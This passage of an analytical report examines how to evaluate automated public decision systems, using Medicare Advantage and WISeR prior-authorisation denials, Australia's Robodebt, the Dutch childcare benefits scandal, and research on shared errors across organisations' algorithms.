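The report also gives a reason to doubt that few appeals mean few mistakes. In 2016, insurers denied 2.4 million requests under 18 contracts and received only 1,838 appeals. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, audited 140 contracts in 2015 and found that for 45% of the contracts, insurers had sent denial letters with missing or incorrect information. Patients who don't know why the insurer refused, or how to appeal, are less likely to object.

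The inspector general later took a random sample, as the imaginary office did. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) had experts review denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. It estimated that 13% of the denied prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules, and that 18% of the denied payment requests met both those rules and the insurers' billing rules. These shares are far below 75%, but they come from different years and a different mix of cases. The reviewers also worked from the existing files, while an appellant can add documents.

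The sample allows a rough estimate of the share of wrongful denials that are corrected on appeal. In 2018, insurers denied 1.5 million prior authorisation requests and overturned 86,193 of those denials on appeal. If 13% of the denied requests met the coverage rules, as in the sample, then 195,000 denials were wrongful and appeals corrected at most 44% of them. The true share would be lower if some of the successful appeals depended on new documents. Because the estimate applies one week's results from large insurers to the whole programme a year earlier, it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement.

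### The 2026 figures for care after hospital

In June 2026 the HHS inspector general (HHS OIG) published two reports on requests for care after a hospital stay, using June 2024 data from 19 insurers. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, from the health policy organisation KFF, compiles the appeal rates. The last column of the table below applies the formula from the imaginary office.

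| Type of care | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Possible wrongful denials per 1,000, if rulings are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 18% | 95% | 171 to 991 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 133 to 823 |
| Long-term hospital | 36% | 36% | 130 to 770 |

The congressional letter applies the 95% figure to all care after a hospital stay, but the figure covers only skilled nursing. The reversal rates also make the three services look more different than the evidence can prove. The rate for skilled nursing is more than twice that of either other service, but its minimum number of wrongful denials is only about 30% higher, because fewer skilled nursing patients appealed.

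Insurers reversed 95% of the skilled nursing denials that patients appealed, which is troubling even without an error rate. Whether patients got care could depend on whether they were strong enough to appeal or had a relative who could do it for them. Better documents may explain some of the reversals, and patients with weak cases may not have appealed. Insurers also differ, reversing between 14% and 86% of appealed rehabilitation denials. KFF adds that an initial denial delayed care by five to six days on average, during which many patients faced daily charges for staying in hospital.

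### Which denials come from software

These percentages don't measure the effect of AI, because they count denials by people and by software together. The 2022 review traced most of the mistaken payment denials to staff errors, such as overlooking a document, and to systems that insurers had programmed or updated incorrectly. Some insurers refused advanced scans because the patient had not had an X-ray first, although Medicare's rules did not require one, and a clerk following a checklist could make the same mistake.

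Comparing contractors is slightly more informative. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, processed half of the skilled nursing requests in the 2026 report. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. These figures are a good reason to investigate naviHealth, but the companies' patients may differ, and the figures don't show which denials software recommended. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026) write in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* that reported cases of AI-assisted blanket denials have increased. The increase may mean that the practice has spread or that more people are looking for it.

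To isolate the software's effect, an insurer would have to record the software's recommendation on each request, the reviewer's decision and the time the reviewer spent. Evaluators could then randomly sample denials of the same service with and without a software recommendation. HHS OIG has asked CMS to collect data on every request, including the service and the contractor, but those two fields would not identify the software's recommendations. CMS has neither accepted nor rejected the proposal, which HHS OIG lists as open.

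### How WISeR pays its contractors

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026, when CMS launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. The pilot covers six states and should run until the end of 2031. It applies to services such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. In each state, a private company reviews requests using AI. Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) explained before the launch that doctors can treat a patient without requesting authorisation first, but they face a review afterwards.

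CMS pays each WISeR company a share of the savings from requests that do not end in a paid claim. By contrast, it covers the review costs of the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (2026). If a patient gets a denial reversed on appeal, the WISeR company earns nothing from it, and CMS cuts the company's pay if it scores badly on quality. However, that cut is only 5–10%, according to CMS records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing the agency and began publishing in September 2026.

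Much of the incentive to deny valid claims remains under these terms. Suppose a contractor reviews the imaginary office's 1,000 flagged claims, all worth the same amount. If it denies only the 400 bad claims, it earns 400 fees. If it denies all 1,000 and loses 80 on appeal, it earns 920 fees, or 828 after a 10% quality cut. Denying everything therefore earns the contractor about twice as much, even after the cut, and would earn it more if fewer people appealed. CMS can also impose a stronger sanction, removing a company from the pilot for inappropriate denials. This example illustrates the payment rules and is not evidence that any company has behaved this way.

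### Clinician review

CMS's main safeguard is that a licensed clinician must decide every recommendation not to pay. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) describes this policy and EFF's doubts about whether reviewers have enough time and authority to overrule the software. As with judges and caseworkers, requiring human review doesn't establish how often the reviewer overrides the software.

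The best available figures come from Texas. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there were approved at first, rising to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests they reviewed (22 of every 38). This suggests that they did more than sign off on denials, but also that the first screen delayed many valid requests. The head of Humata Health, the contractor in Oklahoma, told Think Global Health that it approves 88% of requests immediately and sends the rest to a physician and a nurse.

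Elsewhere, contractors denied far more. Two companies together denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, denied more than it approved. Approval rates for prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage exceed 92%, but the comparison is unfair to WISeR because CMS chose services it suspected doctors of overusing. Denial rates would be high if doctors were overusing those services, but also if contractors were refusing valid requests.

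Automation can also produce approvals, as it did in Ohio. About a month before the launch, the state's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Even so, doctors there complained of long waits in March, and one reported waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number required for a claim. An evaluator who counted only denials and reversals could have rated Ohio the best of the six states, even though patients there were waiting in pain.

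### How long patients waited

CMS requires contractors to answer within three days. The reported waits vary greatly, partly because they were measured between different start and end points.

| Reported wait | Where | Who compiled it |
|---|---|---|
| One to about three days | Pilot contractors | CMS, from initial reports |
| 15–20 days on average | University of Washington's medical system | The medical system, April 2026 |
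| Four to eight weeks, up from about two | 16 hospitals in Washington state | The state hospital association, April 2026 |
| Up to 23 days, with 459 cases awaiting a letter | New Jersey | CMS, in a February letter to the contractor |
| 83 days for one request | A pilot contractor | An internal status report that EFF obtained |

Members of Congress argue in their letter that CMS counts the wait as over when the contractor decides, even though the doctor may not yet have received the tracking number. In Arizona, for example, CMS learned in late February that the contractor, Zyter, had not sent any decision letters to patients or providers. Zyter replied that the problem was technical and had not affected its clinical reviews. Even if both claims are true, patients cannot act on a decision they have not received.

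Averages can also leave out the longest waits. If a contractor answers 90 requests in two days each and leaves ten unanswered for 80 days, its average time for completed decisions is two days. Evaluators should report how many requests are still open and how old they are, along with the median wait and the slowest tenth of waits.

The hospital figures have weaknesses too. They come from *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report by the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposes the pilot. The report draws on hospitals that have an interest in ending the pilot. It also describes the four to eight weeks as the wait for approval in one place and as the time to complete the procedure in another.

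The same report describes a patient whose case would count in a reversal rate only as a successful appeal. Michael Edgerly, aged 78, needed an injection for severe back pain, and the contractor denied it on 4 March. His provider appealed and won on 30 March, more than seven weeks after first applying. In the meantime, Edgerly could not drive or leave the house and had to cancel an anniversary cruise.

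CMS acted on early warnings. Between January and March, it wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing letters and denial patterns, and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay. The New Jersey contractor said it had resolved most causes of its backlog, and Zyter said it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February. The letters show that the agency could notice problems and demand corrections, though Hanson notes that they do not establish that patients lost necessary care. Later waiting times would show whether the agency's demands worked.

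### The government's case and the missing figures

CMS argues that the pilot will protect patients from unnecessary procedures and Medicare from waste. It cites an estimate that waste accounts for about a quarter of American health spending. The pilot has not changed what Medicare covers, and patients keep the right to appeal. Doctors with high approval rates may also earn an exemption from prior authorisation, which would reduce the burden on those whose requests are usually valid.

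In February, KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) predicted a modest effect in the first year. The selected services made up 5.3% of spending in the part of traditional Medicare that covers outpatient care, and about 207,500 people in the six states used one of them in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of the spending on these services, mainly because their price had soared, and prior authorisation does not lower prices. CMS separately cut its payment rates for skin substitutes nationwide, which it expected to reduce spending on them by nearly 90%. But only 9% of the patients received skin substitutes, while 86% received treatment for orthopaedic pain. The new paperwork therefore falls mostly on pain patients, whose treatment accounts for little of the spending CMS wants to control.

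The pilot has reduced the use of these services. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the six states with others before and after the launch. In the first six months, use of steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and use of the other selected services fell by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but then left out showed no significant change, so prior authorisation is the likely cause. The effect faded in the second quarter, and the study could not show whether the procedures patients went without would have helped them.

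Appeal records include only requests that were refused. The inspector general warned in 2018 that frequent denials could discourage providers from ordering even necessary treatment. If a doctor stops offering an injection for this reason, the patient has no refusal to appeal and doesn't appear in the records. To find such patients, evaluators need to track treatment and health among everyone who might have needed the injection.

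In their June letter, the members of Congress asked CMS for each state's appeal and reversal rates, full distribution of waiting times, and share of denied requests that eventually led to payment. They wrote that CMS had not yet released comprehensive data. Think Global Health asked the Texas and Oklahoma contractors about such figures, and both referred its questions to CMS. Much of the detail about the pilot has come from records released through EFF's lawsuit, including over 800 pages that Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced on 27 October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The letters and status reports document failures, but they mostly cover the first few months, when problems were probably at their worst.

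The pilot's future is uncertain. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against considering a repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled. In November, WISeR was still running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December.

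CMS has said it will audit the contractors' decisions. It could review 100 randomly chosen unappealed denials in each state, estimate the state's error rate for all such denials to within about ten percentage points, and publish the results.

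## How inquiries and fieldwork trace changes in rules and responsibility

Appeal records can show that an agency keeps losing on the same grounds, but not who read the rulings or why the agency kept its rule. Investigators have to work that out from documents, testimony and observation, as they have for two welfare scandals, Robodebt in Australia and the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands.

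### Process tracing

Social scientists call this kind of reconstruction process tracing. The investigator builds a timeline of a single case, compares the written rules with what staff did, and establishes who knew about any difference and who could have stopped it. The investigator then tests rival explanations by asking what evidence each would have left behind.

Suppose the managers of the imaginary benefits office say they began stopping payments because fraud was rising, while a critic says they wanted to save money. A memo calling for "stronger controls" fits both stories, so it settles nothing. A budget that counted the savings before anyone had measured fraud is more useful. If *E* is a piece of evidence, and *H* and *R* are rival explanations, the strength of the evidence for *H* over *R* is

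P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | *R*)

If such a budget would turn up in 80% of offices that wanted to save money and 20% of those responding to fraud, finding it multiplies the odds that the critic is right by four. Investigators rarely know these percentages, but thinking about the ratio keeps them from treating every embarrassing document as proof.

Dedyaev used process tracing to compare the six American welfare systems, examining each at two or more points in time with the same questions. One question was who bears the consequences when a system wrongly flags someone. Fixed questions make it harder for a researcher to pick only the details that suit a theory.

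### What documents, interviews and observation add

Documents are usually the best evidence of what people knew on a given day, and some inquiries can compel agencies to hand them over. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, issued 180 notices to produce documents and received more than 958,000. It also heard 115 witnesses.

Interviews can cover motives and meetings that left no minutes, such as those in October 2014 at which two departments discussed the idea behind Robodebt. But witnesses forget, and some protect themselves. A government summary of the Commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes one manager who said she had told her successor about legal advice against the scheme. He denied it, pointing to an email she had sent him headed "robo debt – context" that left the advice out, and the Commission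 believed him.

Observers can also notice work that staff don't think to mention. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a qualitative study of an American agency, found caseworkers doing "repair work" to keep cases moving when algorithms disrupted them. An accuracy test would not count this work. The study also describes a simple tool that led to better outcomes for families after the agency invested heavily in the conditions for using it well. Fieldwork can therefore detect improvement as well as damage, though usually in only one or two places at a time.

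### Mapping control and feedback

System-safety analysis, a method from engineering, helps investigators decide where to look. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes a four-step version, STPA. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, diagram who controls what and which feedback each controller receives, identify control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how those actions could lead to a loss. A related method, CAST, examines accidents after they happen.

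*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives the example of a city that uses an algorithm to decide welfare eligibility. The loss is a wrongful denial of benefits, and the diagram includes the city's risk assessments and appeal routes as well as the algorithm. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) shows why the wider diagram matters in medicine. A model that sends alerts to clinicians could pass an accuracy or fairness audit and still lead to patient harm if a clinician trusts an imperfect alert too much or misreads it.

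The diagram is always incomplete. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends this kind of analysis but warns that the more detailed it is, the more likely people are to take passing it as proof of safety. Investigators can still use the diagram to examine why nobody stopped a scheme, by asking for each line of feedback whether a warning existed, whether it reached someone with the power to act, and what that person did.

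### How income averaging created debts in Australia

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover welfare overpayments, began with pilots in 2015. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, compared the income people had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but employers often reported one total for a whole year. Where nobody supplied better information, DHS divided the total evenly between the fortnights.

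A casual worker might earn A$26,000 in a year by working 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, and claim benefits only in the other 13, when she earns nothing. Averaging spreads her annual income evenly, at A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so it looks as if she hid earnings every time she claimed.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. With no earnings she is entitled to A$600, but with A$1,000 she would be entitled to only A$200. If *b*(*y*) is the benefit due on fortnightly earnings *y*, and *ȳ* is the average, her false debt is the sum of *b*(*y*) − *b*(*ȳ*) over the fortnights in which she claimed:

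13 × (600 − 200) = A$5,200

Robodebt typically added a 10% penalty, which brings the bill to A$5,720. She owes nothing, although the tax office's figure for her annual income is correct to the dollar.

Averaging works for someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight but fails for people with irregular work, who are more likely to need benefits for part of the year. Peter Whiteford, who prepared an expert report for the Royal Commission, writes on Austaxpolicy that students were especially vulnerable because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

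### The reversed burden of proof

For years, DHS had matched its records with the tax office's and treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the average reflected their real income.

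Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the discrepancy. DHS could ask about income from five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. It left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so people would have to respond online. Some recipients confirmed online that the annual figure was right, without any warning that DHS would average it and charge them a debt. Others had moved house and never received the letter. By 27 January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

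DHS defended the scheme by reporting that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate. Both interpretations rely on the debts being real. Because DHS could assign a debt to someone who did not reply, unanswered letters could raise the 80% figure.

### Who knew, and who could have stopped it

The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare law, while DHS ran the payments. The timeline below combines events from the Commission's overview and the government summary.

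| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | In DHS's own analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differ from the amounts calculated by hand | DHS keeps developing the proposal |
| Late 2014 | DSS lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | The proposal Cabinet approves in March 2015 doesn't mention averaging and says no new law is needed |
| 2015 | About 60% of people in the pilots don't respond | A draft brief for the head of DHS goes no further |
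| January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had already warned her managers, emails the head of DHS | The head of DHS fails to engage with her concerns |
| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging is unlawful | DHS neither appeals nor stops averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm, Clayton Utz, tells DSS that the law does not permit averaging | DSS leaves the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | DHS's successor tells its minister five weeks later, and the government ends debts raised solely by averaging in November |

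Officials removed the reference to averaging before the proposal reached Cabinet, but the Commission concluded that nobody closely involved could have believed the proposal had fundamentally changed. If averaging itself had been dropped, most of the expected savings should have disappeared too. They fell only from A$1.2 billion in the February 2015 version to A$1.1 billion in the March version, still from 866,857 reviews. However, the Commission could not conclude that two of the officials involved in removing the reference had intended to mislead Cabinet.

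The software contributed to Robodebt's harm, but the unlawful use of averaging didn't depend on it. A manual version launched in July 2015 also used averaging, and in 2017 the government added a manual step before each averaged debt but kept the method. Automation let DHS go from reviewing about 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 letters a week. The Commission called the removal of people from the process "a key factor in the harm it did".

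Like a bias audit, an outside inquiry can give a scheme undeserved credibility if the agency controls the evidence. One such inquiry helped Robodebt survive. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, examined the scheme in early 2017. The Department of Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with the false explanation that the Department of Human Services had since changed the process. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was legal.

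### What happened to the tribunal rulings

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, federal judge Kyrou (2024) said the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022. In about 114 decisions, it accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. These decisions were private, so someone who won had no way to alert others with the same problem.

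DHS corrected the individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not challenge the adverse rulings at the tribunal's second tier, which usually publishes its decisions, or mention those rulings to the tribunal in later cases. In May 2018 an official recommended against one challenge partly because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". A reversal rate could have shown that DHS was losing, but not that it had a reason to leave the rulings unchallenged.

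The head of appeals at DHS told the Royal Commission that she had not read the March 2017 ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports her explanation that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. But she had already sent DHS's chief lawyer a list of the relevant rulings in April and May 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a Federal Court judgment that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by heeding the rulings or appealing them to a court.

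### Refunds and the dispute over intent

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Some of these people had owed money, but the refunds covered any debt based even partly on averaging. The scheme was supposed to save A$4.77 billion, but it saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million, including the cost of winding it up.

Compensation came on top of the refunds. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the payments made in 2022 at about A$112 million, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026. SBS notes that the original 2021 settlement did not account for information that the Royal Commission later uncovered. That information therefore changed what victims could obtain, as well as the historical record.

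Investigators still disagree about individual responsibility. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the resulting report, found that a DHS general manager had intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015 and that a DSS deputy secretary had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including the former head of DHS. The Royal Commission had concluded that this official knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent.

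The two conclusions don't strictly contradict each other, because corrupt conduct has its own legal definition. But they show that even a very large archive can be better evidence of what a person received than of what they intended. Evidence of what people received is often enough to evaluate the institution. DHS needed a way to act on adverse rulings whether its managers were dishonest, frightened or busy.

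### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved the repayment rule, the tax authority and the courts, as well as a computer model that helped choose which parents the authority checked. Examining these roles separately shows that the model was not responsible for the whole scandal.

The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's risk model, which scored applications and marked some as suspicious, used whether an applicant was Dutch as one indicator. The regulator's statement, *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, treats this as separate from two other violations. The tax authority had kept data on people's dual nationality that it no longer needed, and still held records on 1.4 million people in May 2018. It had also used applicants' nationality in its work against organised fraud. IAPP's *Dutch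 DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports the resulting fine.

The tax authority also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, separate from its risk model. According to DutchNews (2021), the list contained 270,000 names, including children and parents caught up in the benefits scandal. Testing the risk model would not have revealed how officials used this list.

Once the authority had selected a family, the repayment rule determined how much a mistake cost. Parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to estimate their own income. Under the "all-or-nothing" approach, a small shortcoming in an application could mean repaying the whole benefit. In a speech presenting a parliamentary inquiry's findings, the inquiry's chair, van Nispen (2024), partly blamed legislators for leaving a key article of the law unclear and including no hardship clause that would have let officials make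 exceptions.

An invented example shows how much the repayment rule mattered. Suppose the authority checks 1,000 parents who each received €10,000 and finds that 200 of them cannot account for €10. Reclaiming only the unexplained money would cost these parents €2,000 in total, while all-or-nothing repayment would cost them €2 million. If a perfect model directed all 1,000 checks to parents with a €10 shortfall, repayments would rise to €10 million, so the more accurate model would do five times as much damage under this rule. Equal error rates for Dutch and foreign parents would spread the damage more evenly but would not reduce the total.

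The tax authority made it harder for parents to defend themselves. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes officials who demanded more evidence but refused to say what was missing or which information they thought was wrong. The authority also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence. In a speech, *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (2020), the chair of an earlier parliamentary committee criticised how the authority applied that label. He said it had run the benefit as a mass process with no room for the details of individual cases.

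The courts could have limited the damage. DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) quotes Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, who argued that the law did not oblige the tax office to reclaim €10,000 over an unjustified €10. If he was right, the judges of the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, did not have to approve such demands either. Their rulings could therefore make a discretionary practice look like a legal requirement. The reversal rate on appeal would have been a misleading measure, because a low rate could mean that the judges shared the tax office's mistake.

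Successive inquiries looked at different parts of this chain. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the 2020 report of van Dam's committee in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, investigated what ministers had known and why the harsh approach had lasted so long. *Blind voor mens en recht*, the Tweede Kamer's 2024 report, which van Nispen presented, examined why the scandal had been possible. Van Dam had already said that the executive, the legislature and the courts all had reason to examine their own conduct. An evaluator who studied only the tax office's software would have missed the roles of the legislature and the courts.

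### What accuracy tests could have found

Accuracy tests would have been of some use in both countries. DHS's 2014 analysis was such a test, and its result should have alarmed anyone who saw it. In the Netherlands, checking the model's inputs would have shown that they included nationality, and a bias audit might have found its effect on who was selected.

The Royal Commission traced what officials did with the bad result, from the words missing from the Cabinet proposal to the rulings that DHS chose not to appeal. A better accuracy test would not have helped, because officials would have ignored that result too. The Dutch inquiries found a rule that could ruin a family even when the model had correctly identified a mistake.

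### Hindsight, scandals and delay

Investigators know the outcome, so warnings can look clearer to them than they did at the time. Some independent decision-makers thought averaging could be appropriate, and accepted it in the 114 tribunal decisions. A fair inquiry judges people by the information they had then. The Royal Commission found, for example, that the human services minister in 2015 was entitled to rely on the Cabinet proposal's assurance that no new law was needed. But Scott Morrison, the social services minister, had signed an earlier document stating that the law would have to change, and the Commission said he should have asked why the advice had changed. Morrison was among the four people later cleared of corrupt conduct.

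Studying only scandals also makes it hard to know which warnings matter. Suppose one programme in 50 becomes a scandal, and staff raise serious concerns before every scandal but also in half of the programmes that turn out well. Among 1,000 programmes, staff would raise concerns in 20 that become scandals and 490 that turn out well. A programme with warnings would therefore have only about a 4% chance of becoming a scandal (20 ÷ 510). To find better signs, researchers would need to trace programmes that went well, and ones that officials corrected early, as carefully as they trace scandals.

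Inquiries are also slow. The Royal Commission reported almost nine years after DSS's lawyers first advised against averaging, and some victims will wait until at least mid-2028 for individually assessed compensation. Two cases cannot show how often such failures happen. In both, governments demanded money from people who could not take their claim to another welfare state, so the same sequence may be less likely where people can easily leave.

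### Early signs an agency could log

Agencies could record some of the evidence as they go instead of leaving an inquiry to reconstruct it. The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) include systems for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials and better ways for front-line staff to give feedback. It also recommended that DSS either finalise draft legal advice within three months or write down why not. These ideas, together with the timeline, suggest a short log:

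| Early sign | What to record |
|---|---|
| The agency loses repeatedly for the same reason | The reason for each adverse ruling, whether the agency appealed, and any change to the rule |
| Silence counts as proof | The share of adverse decisions made without a reply, and whether letters reached people |
| The public has to prove more | The date, author and reason for each change to evidence requirements, letters or deadlines |
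| Legal advice stays unfinished | The age of each draft, who has seen it, and why nobody has finalised it |
| Staff warnings go nowhere | The date of each warning, who received it, and the reply |

A single entry would prove little, because some warnings may be common in sound programmes. The log would be most useful for spotting combinations of warnings, such as a rule that staff and tribunals both dispute while legal advice on it is still in draft. It could also show that an appeal system has worked, for example if an agency loses three cases, changes the rule and stops losing on that ground.

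Managers can undermine an internal log by not putting bad news in writing. The Royal Commission thought the head of DHS might have received the 2015 pilot results orally because she preferred not to have them in writing. Australia has therefore given part of the job to an outside body, its new Administrative Review Tribunal. The law that created it requires its president to report systemic problems to ministers and agencies, and the tribunal to publish decisions with major legal or policy implications. Kyrou thinks these powers would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017, but concedes DHS could have tried to avoid a ruling by offering to settle.

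Terry Carney, who made the March 2017 ruling as a tribunal member, tests the reforms in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) by imagining another flawed automated scheme. Carney first asks how citizens would discover that automation might be the problem. A tribunal can report a pattern only after enough people have appealed, so someone outside the agency should also see the log's figures on unanswered letters and staff warnings. DHS managers had both in Robodebt's first two years.

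## Measuring dependence on suppliers and shared errors across organisations

An agency's log covers only that agency, so it cannot show a problem caused by the combination of several organisations' decisions. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to three employers, and each employer rejects 200 of them. If the employers decide independently, about eight people will get three rejections. If they all use the same software with the same settings, 200 people will be rejected by all three. Each employer's rejection rate, accuracy and bias audit could be the same in both cases.

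*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the term to similar systems, such as those that share training data. A firm that supplies all three employers also has what Lazar calls concentrated power, because its choice of pass mark affects applicants to all of them.

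### Outcome homogenisation

Outcome homogenisation occurs when many organisations refuse or fail the same people more often than independent decisions would. Bommasani and colleagues measure it as a ratio:

outcome homogenisation = share of people refused by everyone / product of the organisations' refusal rates

If three employers each reject 20% of applicants independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of people who apply to all three should be rejected by all of them. If the observed share is 8%, the ratio of observed to expected is 10, whereas independent decisions would give a ratio of about 1. Calculating this ratio requires tracking the same people across employers, and a single employer normally lacks the records to do this.

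The ratio's maximum depends on how selective the employers are. If all three reject the same 20% of applicants, the ratio is 25 (0.2 ÷ 0.008). If all three reject the same 50%, it is 4 (0.5 ÷ 0.125), even though far more people are shut out. Evaluators should therefore report the share of applicants rejected by every employer alongside the ratio.

Shared job requirements raise the ratio too. Suppose the job requires a licence that 100 of the 1,000 applicants lack. Each employer rejects those 100, and independently rejects another 100 of the 900 who have the licence. A licensed applicant has a (1/9)³, or 1 in 729, chance of three rejections, so this happens to about one of the 900. All three employers therefore reject about 101 people, and the ratio is nearly 13, higher than in the first example, although the employers share only a reasonable rule. Among licensed applicants the ratio is 1,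 because the employers' decisions about them are independent.

An evaluator can correct the measure by comparing equally qualified people, but must first decide what counts as a qualification. If every employer's software marks people down for a gap in employment, treating the gap as a lack of qualification will remove the effect the measure was meant to detect.

### Testing several systems on the same cases

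Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing training data raises the ratio. They trained groups of models either on the same people's records or on separate samples from the same population. Sharing usually raised the ratio. On German credit records, models trained either way had almost the same error rates, so an accuracy test could not have revealed the difference. On US Census data, the ratio was higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1, so a bias audit by race would have missed most of the effect.

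Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects on shared failures. Image classifiers built on the same foundation model had fewer failures in common, relative to the number expected by chance, than classifiers trained from scratch. Shared components are therefore a reason to measure outcomes, but listing them cannot replace that measurement.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, using 11 test sets with three systems for each. In every set, all three systems failed on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. The ratios below are calculated from the published error rates.

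| Test set | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (facial expressions) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| AMNIST (speech) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 |

AMNIST has by far the highest ratio, but all three systems failed on only two recordings in 1,000, compared with 129 in 1,000 for DIGIT.

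Some cases are harder than others, which could explain part of the pattern. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone would fit the data only if about a quarter of cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as average, which they consider extreme. All three systems also failed on some photographs of faces even though human labellers had agreed on the expressions.

Improving one system did little for the people whom every system failed. When Amazon's tool for judging whether a text is positive or negative became more accurate on one test set, it fixed 78 texts that it and its two rivals had all got wrong. But it also started failing on 78 others that the rivals already got wrong, so the number of texts that all three got wrong did not fall.

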